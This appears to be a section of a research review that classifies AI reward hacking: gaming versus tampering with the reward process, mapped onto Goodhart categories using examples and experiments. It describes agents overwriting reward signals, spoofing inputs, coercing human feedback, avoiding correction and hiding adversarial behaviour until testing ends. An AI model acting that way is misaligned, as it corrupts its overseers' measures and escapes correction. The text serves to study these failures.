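In both versions of their paper, Everitt and Hutter accept that input tampering is also a special case of reward gaming. The agent that makes fake diamonds exploits a flaw in the reward function, which doesn't check whether the diamonds it sees are real. But reward gaming doesn't always involve input tampering. The CoastRunners boat collected unintended reward without altering how the game registered its hits.

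Whether the fake diamonds count as gaming depends on whether gaming must leave the whole reward process unchanged or only the reward function. The agent exploited a flaw in the function without changing it, but it did change the function's inputs, which are part of the process. Under the first definition, the fake diamonds are therefore tampering and not gaming. The 2018 agenda on reward modelling classified specially crafted inputs as gaming, so it can be read as using the second definition.

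The narrower label is still useful because it shows more precisely what the designer needs to repair. Everitt and Hutter point out that their remedy for input tampering, basing rewards on the agent's beliefs, does not address other forms of gaming.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, divides reward hacking differently, into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting an environment with too few constraints. It calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints together specify the task. This division doesn't match the one between gaming and tampering. Suppose one bug lets an agent walk through a wall to reach a diamond, and another lets it write to the memory that holds its score. Both bugs are faults in the environment, but only exploiting the second is tampering with the reward process.

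### From three types to two

In the August 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter treated reward function tampering, feedback tampering and input tampering as three separate problems. In March 2021 they moved feedback tampering under reward function tampering, which left two types, and they kept this classification in the peer-reviewed journal article. They made the change because editing the reward function's code and corrupting its training both change the implemented reward function in undesirable ways. In the diagram, the feedback data (D₂) affects the reward (R₂) only through the reward function's parameters (Θ₂).

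Using two types avoids having to decide where training ends and the reward function begins. Suppose an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter listed this as corruption of the reward function. In 2021, they used it as an example of interference with how the function is trained or updated, which they say is sometimes called feedback tampering. Either description is reasonable, and both fall under the merged type. The merged type also covers the agent that walks around the user, which has neither edited any code nor falsified any feedback.

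Three types give more information about where the failure began. An engineer investigating the agent that asked the fool would find nothing wrong with its code or training algorithm, and better computer security would not have prevented the failure. A separate label for feedback directs attention to the people who supply it and how the agent can influence them.

Later writers have used both arrangements. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the division into two as common, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also follows it. *Artificial Id* (2026) lists all three types, but only to compare them with a different danger, an outsider corrupting what an adaptive system observes or remembers. This danger isn't reward tampering in the sense used here, because the agent doesn't cause the corruption.

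Three labels seem better than two for sorting individual failures, because anyone who prefers two can merge the feedback cases into the others later, while separating them later would require going back to each case.

### Tampering with beliefs

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter examined belief tampering, in which an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs alters those beliefs. They concluded that none of the agents in their paper had an incentive for it. An example would be a cleaning robot that edits its memory so that it believes the room is clean. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can choose to believe that the world is perfect.

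They argue that these agents choose each action according to their current beliefs about future states, and an action can change only later beliefs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot expects the room to be clean with probability 0.8 if it cleans and 0.1 if it edits its memory. After the edit, it would be certain that the room was clean. A robot whose goal is a clean room compares 0.8 with 0.1 and cleans. A robot would prefer the edit only if it scored each plan by what it expects to believe afterwards, which would mean comparing 0.8 with 1. Designers could build a robot that scores plans this way, but they would have to make it predict and reward its own future beliefs.

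A diagram can show part of this argument. Let I₂ be the information the agent has in memory at step 2. The only path from I₂ to the reward R₃ goes through the agent's action A₂, so the agent's only possible incentive is to make its memory more informative. Everitt and Hutter note that this covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all, because a full treatment would have to include the diagram as one of its own nodes.

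The argument applies to agents that plan with a model of the world, and Everitt and Hutter warn that the question may be subtler for model-free agents. The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. In practice, a program that searches for policies inside a learned world model often finds ones that score well only because the model is wrong. If the agent is the program and the model together, this is an error in the agent's beliefs. If the agent is the program alone, the model is part of its environment, and the program may well have an incentive to exploit it. Everitt and Hutter expect this failure to be relatively harmless, because the resulting policies usually don't work in the real world.

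An earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a reason not to rely too heavily on beliefs as a safeguard. It examines the proposal to define an agent's utility over the state of its world model and constructs an example in which such an agent still deludes itself, showing that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion.

By 2021 Everitt and Hutter no longer discussed belief tampering separately and instead asked what happens when the agent's predictive model changes. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then reward opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The agent could change the representation by tampering, but ordinary further training could also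 change it.

Cases of belief tampering can still be classified even if it isn't treated as a separate type. If the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input, an agent that falsifies those beliefs to get more reward commits input tampering.

### Other lists of targets

Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, which they have since marked as superseded, has a finer classification. It covers three set-ups: a reward function fixed in advance, a person who supplies the reward directly, and a reward function that the system learns while it operates. For each set-up, they draw a causal graph and go through its nodes. They ask whether each function could be misspecified or misled, and whether the agent could modify it. If the node is a signal or state, they ask whether it could be misleading, and whether the agent could inappropriately modify it.

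This procedure finds gaming and tampering in the same pass, so it is useful for auditing a design. In the set-up without an implemented reward function, it also finds failures that are hard to classify under the later scheme. In one scenario, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives it less than the maximum reward. If the owner's button presses train a reward model, this is feedback tampering. If each press is itself the reward, the owner acts as the reward function, and the threat changes that function's output. The robot does the same thing in both cases, so the label depends on what the button does.

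Majha and colleagues also use causal diagrams, but they number the parts of the agent that it might corrupt.

| What the agent changes | Number in Majha and colleagues | Type in Everitt and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | 1 | Reward function tampering |
| Reward function | 2 | Reward function tampering |
| Observation | 3 | Input tampering |
| Observation function | 4 | Input tampering |
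| Belief | 5 | No separate type |
| Program that updates beliefs | 6 | No separate type |
| User's feedback | Not listed | Feedback tampering (2019), reward function tampering (2021) |

They leave feedback off their list because they assume a person programs the reward function in advance and doesn't update it afterwards. They include beliefs because they are less confident than Everitt and Hutter that good reasoning would protect an agent's beliefs. Even a robot that updates its beliefs perfectly might find the memory address where it stores a belief and overwrite it. They leave open whether such a robot would have an incentive to do this.

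The experiments tested the first four targets in AIXIjs, a simulator for approximations of an idealised reinforcement learner called AIXI. The agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward, and the grid also contains a blue tile that corrupts one part of the agent. In the test of the reward signal, stepping on the blue tile sets every later reward to about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn without tampering. Because their computing power was limited, the agents didn't always find this option, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. These tests confirm that a capable planner will tamper with its reward process when the designer gives it a way to do so. The experiments left out beliefs, so they provide no evidence about that target.

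In the causal diagrams of reward tampering, the agent has an incentive to falsify its observations only if the reward function relies on those observations, which it must in any real system.

Majha and colleagues count tampering with any of the six targets as wireheading, but other writers use the word more narrowly. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal and lists reward function tampering and input tampering separately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for reward hacking that tampers with the observation channel. A report that an agent was wireheading therefore doesn't identify which part of the reward process it changed.

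Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment. This seems too strong if, as Turner argues, an agent can learn to pursue something other than reward. For example, an agent trained in grids where the goal was always red might learn to seek red things. In a new grid with a blue goal, it might walk to a red wall and earn nothing. This could happen even with a correct reward function and an intact reward process, so it would be neither specification gaming nor wireheading.

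## Describing a failure by Goodhart category

We classified tampering by the part of the reward process that the agent had changed. The Goodhart categories apply more widely, because a measure can stop matching the goal even when nobody interferes with the measuring process. Manheim and Garrabrant developed the categories from a list that Garrabrant published in December 2017, and wanted them to be useful in economic regulation and public policy as well as AI.

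### Goals, measures and cut-offs

The model has a set of possible states s and a regulator, which is whoever does the optimising. The goal G and the measure M each assign a number to every state. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G(s), so it relies on M(s). In the simplest case, the regulator picks a cut-off c and keeps only the states with M(s) ≥ c, so a higher cut-off means stronger selection.

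An employer who interviews only applicants with a test score of at least 80 is a regulator in this sense. Selection can also happen without a sharp cut-off. Evolution, for example, makes some states more likely than others from one generation to the next. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only some kind of selection.

### Regressional Goodhart

A measure is rarely exact, so a regulator that selects for a high measure also selects for errors that happen to be favourable. The simple model is

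M = G + normal(μ, σ²),

where the second term is random noise with mean μ and variance σ². A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a lot of noise in its favour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, then

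E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[noise]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction at the end is then ½, so a state that measures 3 is worth 1.5 on average. With a cut-off, the averages are:

| Cut-off c | Share of states kept | Average M | Average G | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

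The shortfall nearly doubles, but the goal also improves. A regulator facing only this problem should still choose the state with the highest measure, but expect that state to be worse than its measure indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with every inexact measure.

Noise is more harmful when large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the states with the highest measures, a higher measure goes with a lower goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation gradually changing from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error thickens.

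A hypothetical sensor reports G correctly 99 percent of the time, and a fault adds 10 to the reading the other 1 percent of the time. If G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the states that pass a cut-off of 1 have an average G of 1.43. A cut-off of 2 raises the average to 1.64, but a cut-off of 3 lowers it to 0.39, because states worth 3 or more are so rare that nearly nine-tenths of the states that pass do so because of a fault. So if the goal gets worse under stronger selection, unusual noise may be the reason, and the decline alone doesn't show that the failure belongs to another category.

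### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between goal and measure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because there may be no sign of it under weak optimisation.

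*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The language model produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the worst one 2 percent. The reward model looks reliable because score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across ordinary outputs, but it gives the worst output the highest score.

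Suppose we draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. A single draw has an average quality of 0.74. With four draws the average rises to 0.84, because the draws usually include the best output and not the worst. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.47, because the worst output has an 87 percent chance of appearing.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. When they drew n answers and kept the best, the large model's score followed the curve

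R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

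Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category in two. With an insufficient model, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the measure is a simplification that is accurate only in the range people have observed. Suppose the cleaning robot does x − 0.1x² units of good by using x litres of bleach, and the designer has seen only days with at most one litre. On those days, the measure M = x is wrong by no more than 0.1. At ten litres, M is 10 but the robot does no good, and at twenty litres it does 20 units of harm. The designer could have found the missing term from a few days of data on heavy bleach use.

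With a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Here x and y stand for different gaps between goal and measure, so even a perfect fit to the observed range will fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. If the gauge is accurate up to 40 metres per second and registers only half of any speed beyond that, a wind of 60 reads as 50. Because the force of wind grows with the square of its speed, an engineer who trusted the reading would underestimate the force by about 30 percent. The regime can also change in the world instead of the instrument. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

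### Selecting a state and intervening on it

In all the cases so far, the regulator chose among states without changing their causes. Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes and the intervention breaks the link between the goal and the measure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system's causal processes intact. In a diagram, this breaks the arrows into the variable. The flame on a gas grill normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the meat still cooks, but the flame no longer indicates whether the gas is on.

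In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a fall in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. A sailor who goes out only when the reading is high will meet fewer storms, but forcing the needle up will not help the sailor avoid them. *Embedded Agency* gives the similar example of carrying an umbrella around to make it rain.

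School grades can illustrate the difference with numbers. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils have learned the material, and a test passes 90 percent of those who have and 10 percent of those who haven't. It passes 54 + 4 = 58 pupils, so an employer who picks at random from those who passed has a 93 percent chance of getting someone who knows the material. If the teacher then changes every fail to a pass, all 100 pupils have passed and the employer's chance falls to 60 percent, the same as it would be without the test.

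Changing the grades is metric manipulation, a kind of causal Goodhart in which the regulator sets the measure directly without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example and also describe two other kinds of causal Goodhart.

In an intermediary intervention, the regulator sets a variable that lies between the goal and the measure. For example, pupils' knowledge affects their answers, and the answers determine the grade. If a teacher fills in the answer sheets, the answers no longer depend on what the pupils know, so the grade no longer measures their knowledge, even if the marking is perfect.

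In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator sets something that influences both the goal and the measure. Suppose that one test is the measure and another is the goal, and that general test-taking skill contributes to both scores. If the skill and the independent remainder of each score all have variance 1, the scores have a correlation of ½. If a teacher then trains every pupil to the same high level of skill, both scores may well rise, so the result need not be bad. However, the correlation falls to 0, so selecting pupils by the first test no longer helps to find those who would do well on the second.

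A causal failure can happen even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. For example, somebody might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and invalidate the model. Conversely, a regulator that is wrong about the causes can avoid causal Goodhart by never intervening. If it wrongly believes that the measure causes the goal but only selects on the measure, the result may be a worse regressional or extremal failure. One can therefore test for causal Goodhart by asking whether the failure would disappear if the regulator had found a state with the same high measure instead of producing one.

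### Causal Goodhart without tampering

An agent can commit metric manipulation without tampering with its reward process. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) demonstrates this with a simulated dog in Scotland deciding whether to go for a walk.

The next period's weather depends on the current air pressure, which the dog can't see. High pressure brings sunshine 90 percent of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90 percent of the time. The dog can see the present weather and a barometer, which is right 90 percent of the time. At each step it can wait, leave with its coat, leave without it, or press a button that makes the barometer read "high" at the next step. The reward for a walk is:

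| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting and pressing the button each carry a penalty of 1. In the main experiment, the pressure is high or low with equal probability at each step, independently of what it was before.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After a press, the reading contains no information and the chance of sun is ½, so the same walk averages 0. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading, which earns about 4.1 per episode. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low and then leaves without a coat averages about 2.1. If it ignored the button and wore its coat whenever the reading was low, it would average about 3.5.

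Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, waited for a high reading in all ten runs and earned 4.15 on average. DQN, which learns from stored experience that includes data from earlier policies, pressed the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure itself, DQN found the best strategy every time, so the task was not too hard for it. In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one step to the next with probability 0.75. DQN again learned to press the button in every run and averaged 0.87, compared with 3.58 for A2C.

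Ashton's explanation is that DQN's memory doesn't record which action came before each reading. DQN therefore averages the good walks that followed genuine high readings with the disappointing ones that followed a press, which makes every high reading look promising. Ashton had not expected A2C to succeed, because it received the same inadequate information. He suggests that learning only from the current policy may have protected it.

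The barometer has no role in the dog's reward process. The environment always calculates the reward correctly from the coat and the weather. The dog isn't gaming the reward either, since pressing the button gets it less reward. In a causal influence diagram, the reading could affect the reward only through the dog's next decision, so the dog could only have an incentive to make the reading more informative. DQN makes the reading useless through a mistake in learning, not by pursuing an incentive. In this failure, the goal is the agent's own reward and the measure is an instrument reading, so M in the Goodhart model need not be the observed reward.

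The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. It uses one small environment and default settings. Ashton thinks that including past readings and actions in the dog's observations might solve the problem.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after Campbell's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The agent knows which measure the regulator will use, and chooses its own accordingly:

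M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

The subscripts R and A stand for the regulator and the agent, and X is the error in the regulator's measure. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent acts first and keeps only states with M_A = 1, in which G_A and X have the same sign. On its own, this gains the agent nothing, because G_A is still as likely to be −1 as +1. The regulator then keeps only states with M_R = 2, which requires X to be +1. In every remaining state, G_A is also +1, so the agent fully achieves its goal once the regulator has made its selection.

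In this small example, the regulator's goal does no worse than it would without the agent, because their two goals are unrelated. The regulator does worse if the goals conflict, for instance because both need the same resources. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives electricity markets as a real case. Some grids set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. An owner of several power plants can schedule maintenance so that the program produces the prices the owner wants. The energy company Enron did this legally.

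In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent according to the regulator's measure, M_R, so the agent's goal becomes its original goal plus M_R. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a hypothetical example, a town with 1,000 wild cobras pays for 600 dead ones, of which hunters caught 200 in the wild and breeders supplied 400. Going by the measure, the wild population has fallen to 400, but it is really 800. If the town then cancels the bounty and the breeders release 500 snakes, the town ends up with 1,300 wild cobras.

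This is a normal cobra effect, because the breeders intervened on a cause of the measure that the authorities had not considered. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive by selecting. For example, a school paid for high average grades might admit only children who already do well in tests.

An adversary always works through one of the other three mechanisms, by adding to the noise, steering the system into an extreme region or intervening on a cause. The adversarial category therefore identifies who caused a failure but not how it happened, which the other three categories describe.

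Several actors can also cause a failure without conflict. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises its own variable, and the shared outcome improves until the total passes a threshold T, then turns sharply negative. If T is 10 and four agents each contribute 3, no agent comes near the threshold alone, but their total of 12 exceeds it. Overfishing across several regions can work this way. Manheim lists this model under accidental steering, in which several agents together alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Among the four Goodhart categories, it fits best as an extremal failure with several contributors.

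### Questions for a classifier

Choosing a category requires first identifying the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant note that altered grades are metric manipulation only if the teacher is the regulator. If a ministry uses the grades to award bonuses and the teacher alters them to get one, the ministry is the regulator and the failure is a cobra effect. Once the regulator, goal and measure are settled, one can choose a category by answering three questions.

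| Question | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Did the measure rise through selection or intervention? | Intervention | Causal; then identify the variable (shared cause, intermediary or the measure itself) |
| Did one actor cause the failure, or did another with different goals contribute? | Another contributed | Adversarial, in addition to the mechanism it used |
| If by selection, were the selected states inside or outside the observed range? | Inside | Regressional |
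| | Outside | Extremal; then ask whether the model was too simple or the regime changed |

Failures in reinforcement learning are hard to classify as selection or intervention, because training selects among policies, but each policy intervenes in the world by acting on it. If the states in the model are whole policies, the designer has only selected, whereas if they are situations in the world, the agent has intervened. Either choice of states can be reasonable, but anyone classifying a failure should state which they used, because otherwise one person could call the same failure extremal and another could call it causal.

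The category can also depend on facts that the behaviour doesn't reveal. Gao and colleagues use long answers from a language model to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. If answers were long in the training data because they were informative, then informativeness caused both the length and the quality, and adding words will not improve an answer. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. To tell the two apart, one would have to lengthen some answers without adding information and see whether people liked them better.

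Manheim and Garrabrant leave room for more categories by repeating Garrabrant's phrase that there are "(at least) four different mechanisms", and *Embedded Agency* keeps the qualification. *Embedded Agency* also suggests that the four tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. A designer who has dealt with the early ones may therefore not have encountered the later ones yet.

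They also say the four categories often occur together. A company that builds a wind farm on the site with the highest readings has probably picked one where the gauge happened to read too high. If the strongest gusts exceed the gauge's design limit, they will do more damage than the readings suggest. The windmills will also slow the wind. A landowner who hoped to sell the site may have pointed a fan at the gauge.

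## Matching each type of tampering to a Goodhart category

A landowner who points a fan at a wind gauge and an agent that covers its camera with fake diamonds both make an instrument give a false reading. The landowner's trick is an adversarial Goodhart failure that works through a causal intervention. Researchers disagree about whether tampering like the agent's is causal, adversarial or extremal, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open whether it is one of the four categories, a fifth, or "something all its own". In each of these views, the goal is the intended reward and the measure is the observed reward.

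### Tampering as a causal failure

The most detailed matching comes from Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who also co-wrote the 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper. Their 2019 matching starts from a taxonomy that describes an agent's objective in three ways. The ideal specification perfectly describes what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer states, and the revealed specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour.

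Krakovna and Kumar added two more specifications. The model specification is the best approximation to the ideal specification within a chosen formalism, such as the best reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification is the code that actually runs, including the environment's code. Each kind of failure corresponds to a gap between two neighbouring specifications.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart category |
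|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't express everything the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The stated reward function is a poor choice within the formalism | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent exploits a flaw in the running system to tamper | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent doesn't pursue the objective in the code | None assigned |

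In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the design specification is the formula that subtracts rocks from diamonds, and the implementation includes the tiles that hold the weights. The CoastRunners boat belongs in the extremal row because following the course was only a local maximum of the score, and the global maximum was in a kind of play that nobody had designed the score for.

The argument for calling tampering causal rests on a small diagram:

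goal → measure ← W.

Normally the goal affects the measure, so a high reward is evidence of delivered diamonds. W stands for anything else that affects the measure. By setting W, an agent can raise the measure without advancing the goal. Krakovna and Kumar's candidates for W include the status of a shutdown button, the reward function's parameters, the human feedback data and the observation function's parameters. The last three are the nodes Θ, D and Ω, so the diagram covers all three types of tampering.

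Each type of tampering resembles a different subcase of causal Goodhart. If the goal is the number of diamonds in the goal area, the camera's picture lies between the goal and the reward in the causal chain, so covering the lens is an intermediary intervention. Overwriting the reward signal is the plainest case of metric manipulation. Flipping the weight for rocks changes another cause of the measure, which the designer expected to stay constant.

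W can lead to a regressional failure instead of a causal one. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that when a regulator overlooks a cause of the measure and only selects, the overlooked cause may just add noise. Dust that settles on the lens at random therefore makes regressional Goodhart worse, but if the agent puts the dust there to hide rocks, the failure is causal.

The table and the diagram can classify feedback tampering differently. The agent that asks the fool exploits a flaw in the design, not a bug in the code, which would put the failure in the table's extremal row. But the agent also intervenes on the feedback, which makes the failure causal according to the diagram. The diagram's classification seems better here, since it is based on what the agent did and doesn't depend on how much of the set-up the designer wrote down.

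One reader suggested in a comment that outer alignment (giving a system the right training objective) covers the gap between ideal and design, and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue that objective) covers everything after it. The reply was that tampering does not fit this division, because it comes after the design but is an outer alignment problem, since its source is a flawed implementation of the training objective. Everitt and Hutter also describe their subject as solely outer alignment.

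Krakovna and Kumar weren't sure that the model specification properly separates regressional from extremal failures. They also couldn't find a single place for the adversarial category. An adversary can exploit any difference between goal and measure, so they concluded that adversarial failures could occur anywhere between the ideal and the implementation.

### Tampering as an adversarial failure

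Gao and colleagues describe adversarial Goodhart as what happens when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", which would include tampering. Their causal category is narrower than Krakovna and Kumar's and covers cases where nobody has interfered with the measure, such as answers that get longer but no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were not capable enough. They warned that their formulas might break down for models that are.

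*Embedded Agency* argues that a sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so a system's own optimisation can produce an agent that is an adversary of the people who trained it. Testing might not reveal the adversary, because it would prefer to wait until the tests are over before manipulating anything.

Manheim's list of multi-agent failures describes several methods that an adversary might use. In each, an opponent exploits a victim that is itself trying to optimise something:

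- In input spoofing, the opponent supplies false evidence, for example by posting fake reviews.
- In input filtering, it hides some of the true evidence, for example by discouraging reviews from dissatisfied customers.
- In goal co-option, it controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can change the victim's reward function, outputs, inputs or training labels.

All three types of tampering have a counterpart here. The city-management program spoofs feedback by submitting its own preferences, and the agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction filters feedback. Fake diamonds are spoofed inputs, and flipping a weight tile modifies a reward function.

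However, Manheim's opponent modifies somebody else's reward function. If an outsider reprograms a robot to collect rocks, the robot hasn't tampered with anything. To apply the list to tampering, one has to treat the designer or the training process as the victim and the trained agent as the opponent. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an earlier version of the list, includes a broader form of goal co-option, in which the opponent manipulates variables missing from the victim's model of the system. This form suits tampering. For example, a designer who never considered that the agent could choose its own adviser has left out such a variable.

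The adversarial category includes much more than tampering. For example, a chess engine can choose the openings its opponent plays worst, which exploits a weakness in the opponent's model of the game without altering any measurement.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent games an evaluation system from within, from a "Campbell regime", in which the agent degrades the evaluation system itself.

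Wang and Huang's main theorem is that whenever an evaluation leaves out part of a task, the agent games it by shifting effort toward the evaluated part, which lowers total quality. Suppose a task has two equally important aspects, the evaluation covers only one, and the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with one unit of effort would ideally spend half on each, for a total quality of 1.41. But if the evaluation and the true objective influence the agent equally, and the evaluation gives its one aspect the correct weight, then the agent effectively gives the evaluated aspect a weight of 1 and the other a weight of ½. It puts 80 percent of its effort into the evaluated aspect, and total quality falls to 1.34.

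They only conjecture, with a partial formal analysis, that sufficiently capable agents will move on to degrading the evaluation. As they define the Goodhart regime, it excludes tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant treat Campbell's law as a form of adversarial Goodhart, so the difference is mostly about how broadly to apply the term "Goodhart".

### Tampering as an extremal failure

Most actions available to an agent don't tamper with its reward process, but most of those that score extremely well may involve wireheading or manipulating people. *Embedded Agency* suggests that tampering could therefore be a case of extremal Goodhart.

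Suppose that one policy in a thousand tampers and that tampering always earns the highest reward. A designer tries policies at random and keeps the one with the most reward. The chance that the chosen policy tampers is 1 percent after 10 policies, 63 percent after 1,000, and 99 percent after 5,000. The designer has only selected among policies, and the results of weak selection give little indication that strong selection will pick one that tampers.

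Everitt and Hutter's definitions give this reading some support. The intended range of variation for inputs and the intended conditions for the reward function each define a region where the designer is willing to rely on the measure, and an agent that tampers leaves that region.

The observed reward doesn't have to be extreme, though. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes once the measure exceeds some value a. But in the expert-and-fool example, the agent that tampers collects a total reward of 1, while an agent whose user really wants rocks can honestly collect 2. Any cut-off for suspiciously high rewards that caught the tampering would also flag the honest agent. The extremal label therefore fits only if "extreme" refers to how unfamiliar the situation is, rather than to the size of the reward.

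The extremal label also doesn't distinguish tampering from accidents. A robot that wanders into thick fog and a robot that tapes over its lens have both put the camera in conditions where it was never tested, but only the second has tampered with it.

The same event can be both an extremal and a causal failure. Krakovna and Kumar associate extremal failures with selection and causal failures with control. Training selects a policy, which then acts on the world, so a designer examining the choice of policy may see an extremal failure while someone watching the agent sees a causal one.

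### Wireheading as a kind of Goodhart failure

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* looks for a definition that matches how people use the word. Its example is an AI that controls the weather and gets reward for increasing air pressure. Armstrong counts every case below except the last as wireheading. He considers the last a failure of alignment but not a central example of wireheading.

| What the AI does | How Everitt and Hutter's scheme would classify it |
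|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | Reward function tampering |
| Modifies the wire into the counter | Reward function tampering |
| Threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire | Reward function tampering, because these people act as the reward function |
| Sets every barometer to a high reading | Input tampering |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Input tampering |
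| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Reward gaming |

By Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel no longer measures the goal afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. The domes count as wireheading because the air around the barometers is a tiny part of the atmosphere. Adding carbon dioxide changes the whole atmosphere, so it isn't wireheading.

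This leaves a grey area, since the domes could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet. One reader replied that this might not matter much in practice, because no reasonably simple objective would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

Armstrong argues that every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure because the agent maximises a proxy instead of the intended objective. But some Goodhart failures aren't wireheading. For example, a school that teaches to the test optimises a proxy through ordinary methods such as drills and memorisation, without taking control of the marking. Armstrong also thinks the CoastRunners boat probably wasn't wireheading, because hitting targets was most of what its small world contained. Similar behaviour would look more like wireheading in a rich game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect the management of a whole city. Under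 Everitt and Hutter's scheme, it would count as gaming in either game, as long as the agent didn't alter how the game keeps score.

In a reply, Everitt wrote that he had moved away from the term "wireheading" and preferred to divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering. He suggested that, in these terms, Armstrong had defined wireheading as "tampering with goal measurement".

The reply treats gaming and tampering as two kinds of reward hacking, which is consistent with Armstrong's claim about Goodhart. If reward hacking is always a Goodhart failure, both kinds are too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes them less sharply. It treats tampering with an evaluator as one more strategy for exploiting the gap between proxy and true reward, alongside long-winded answers and sycophancy.

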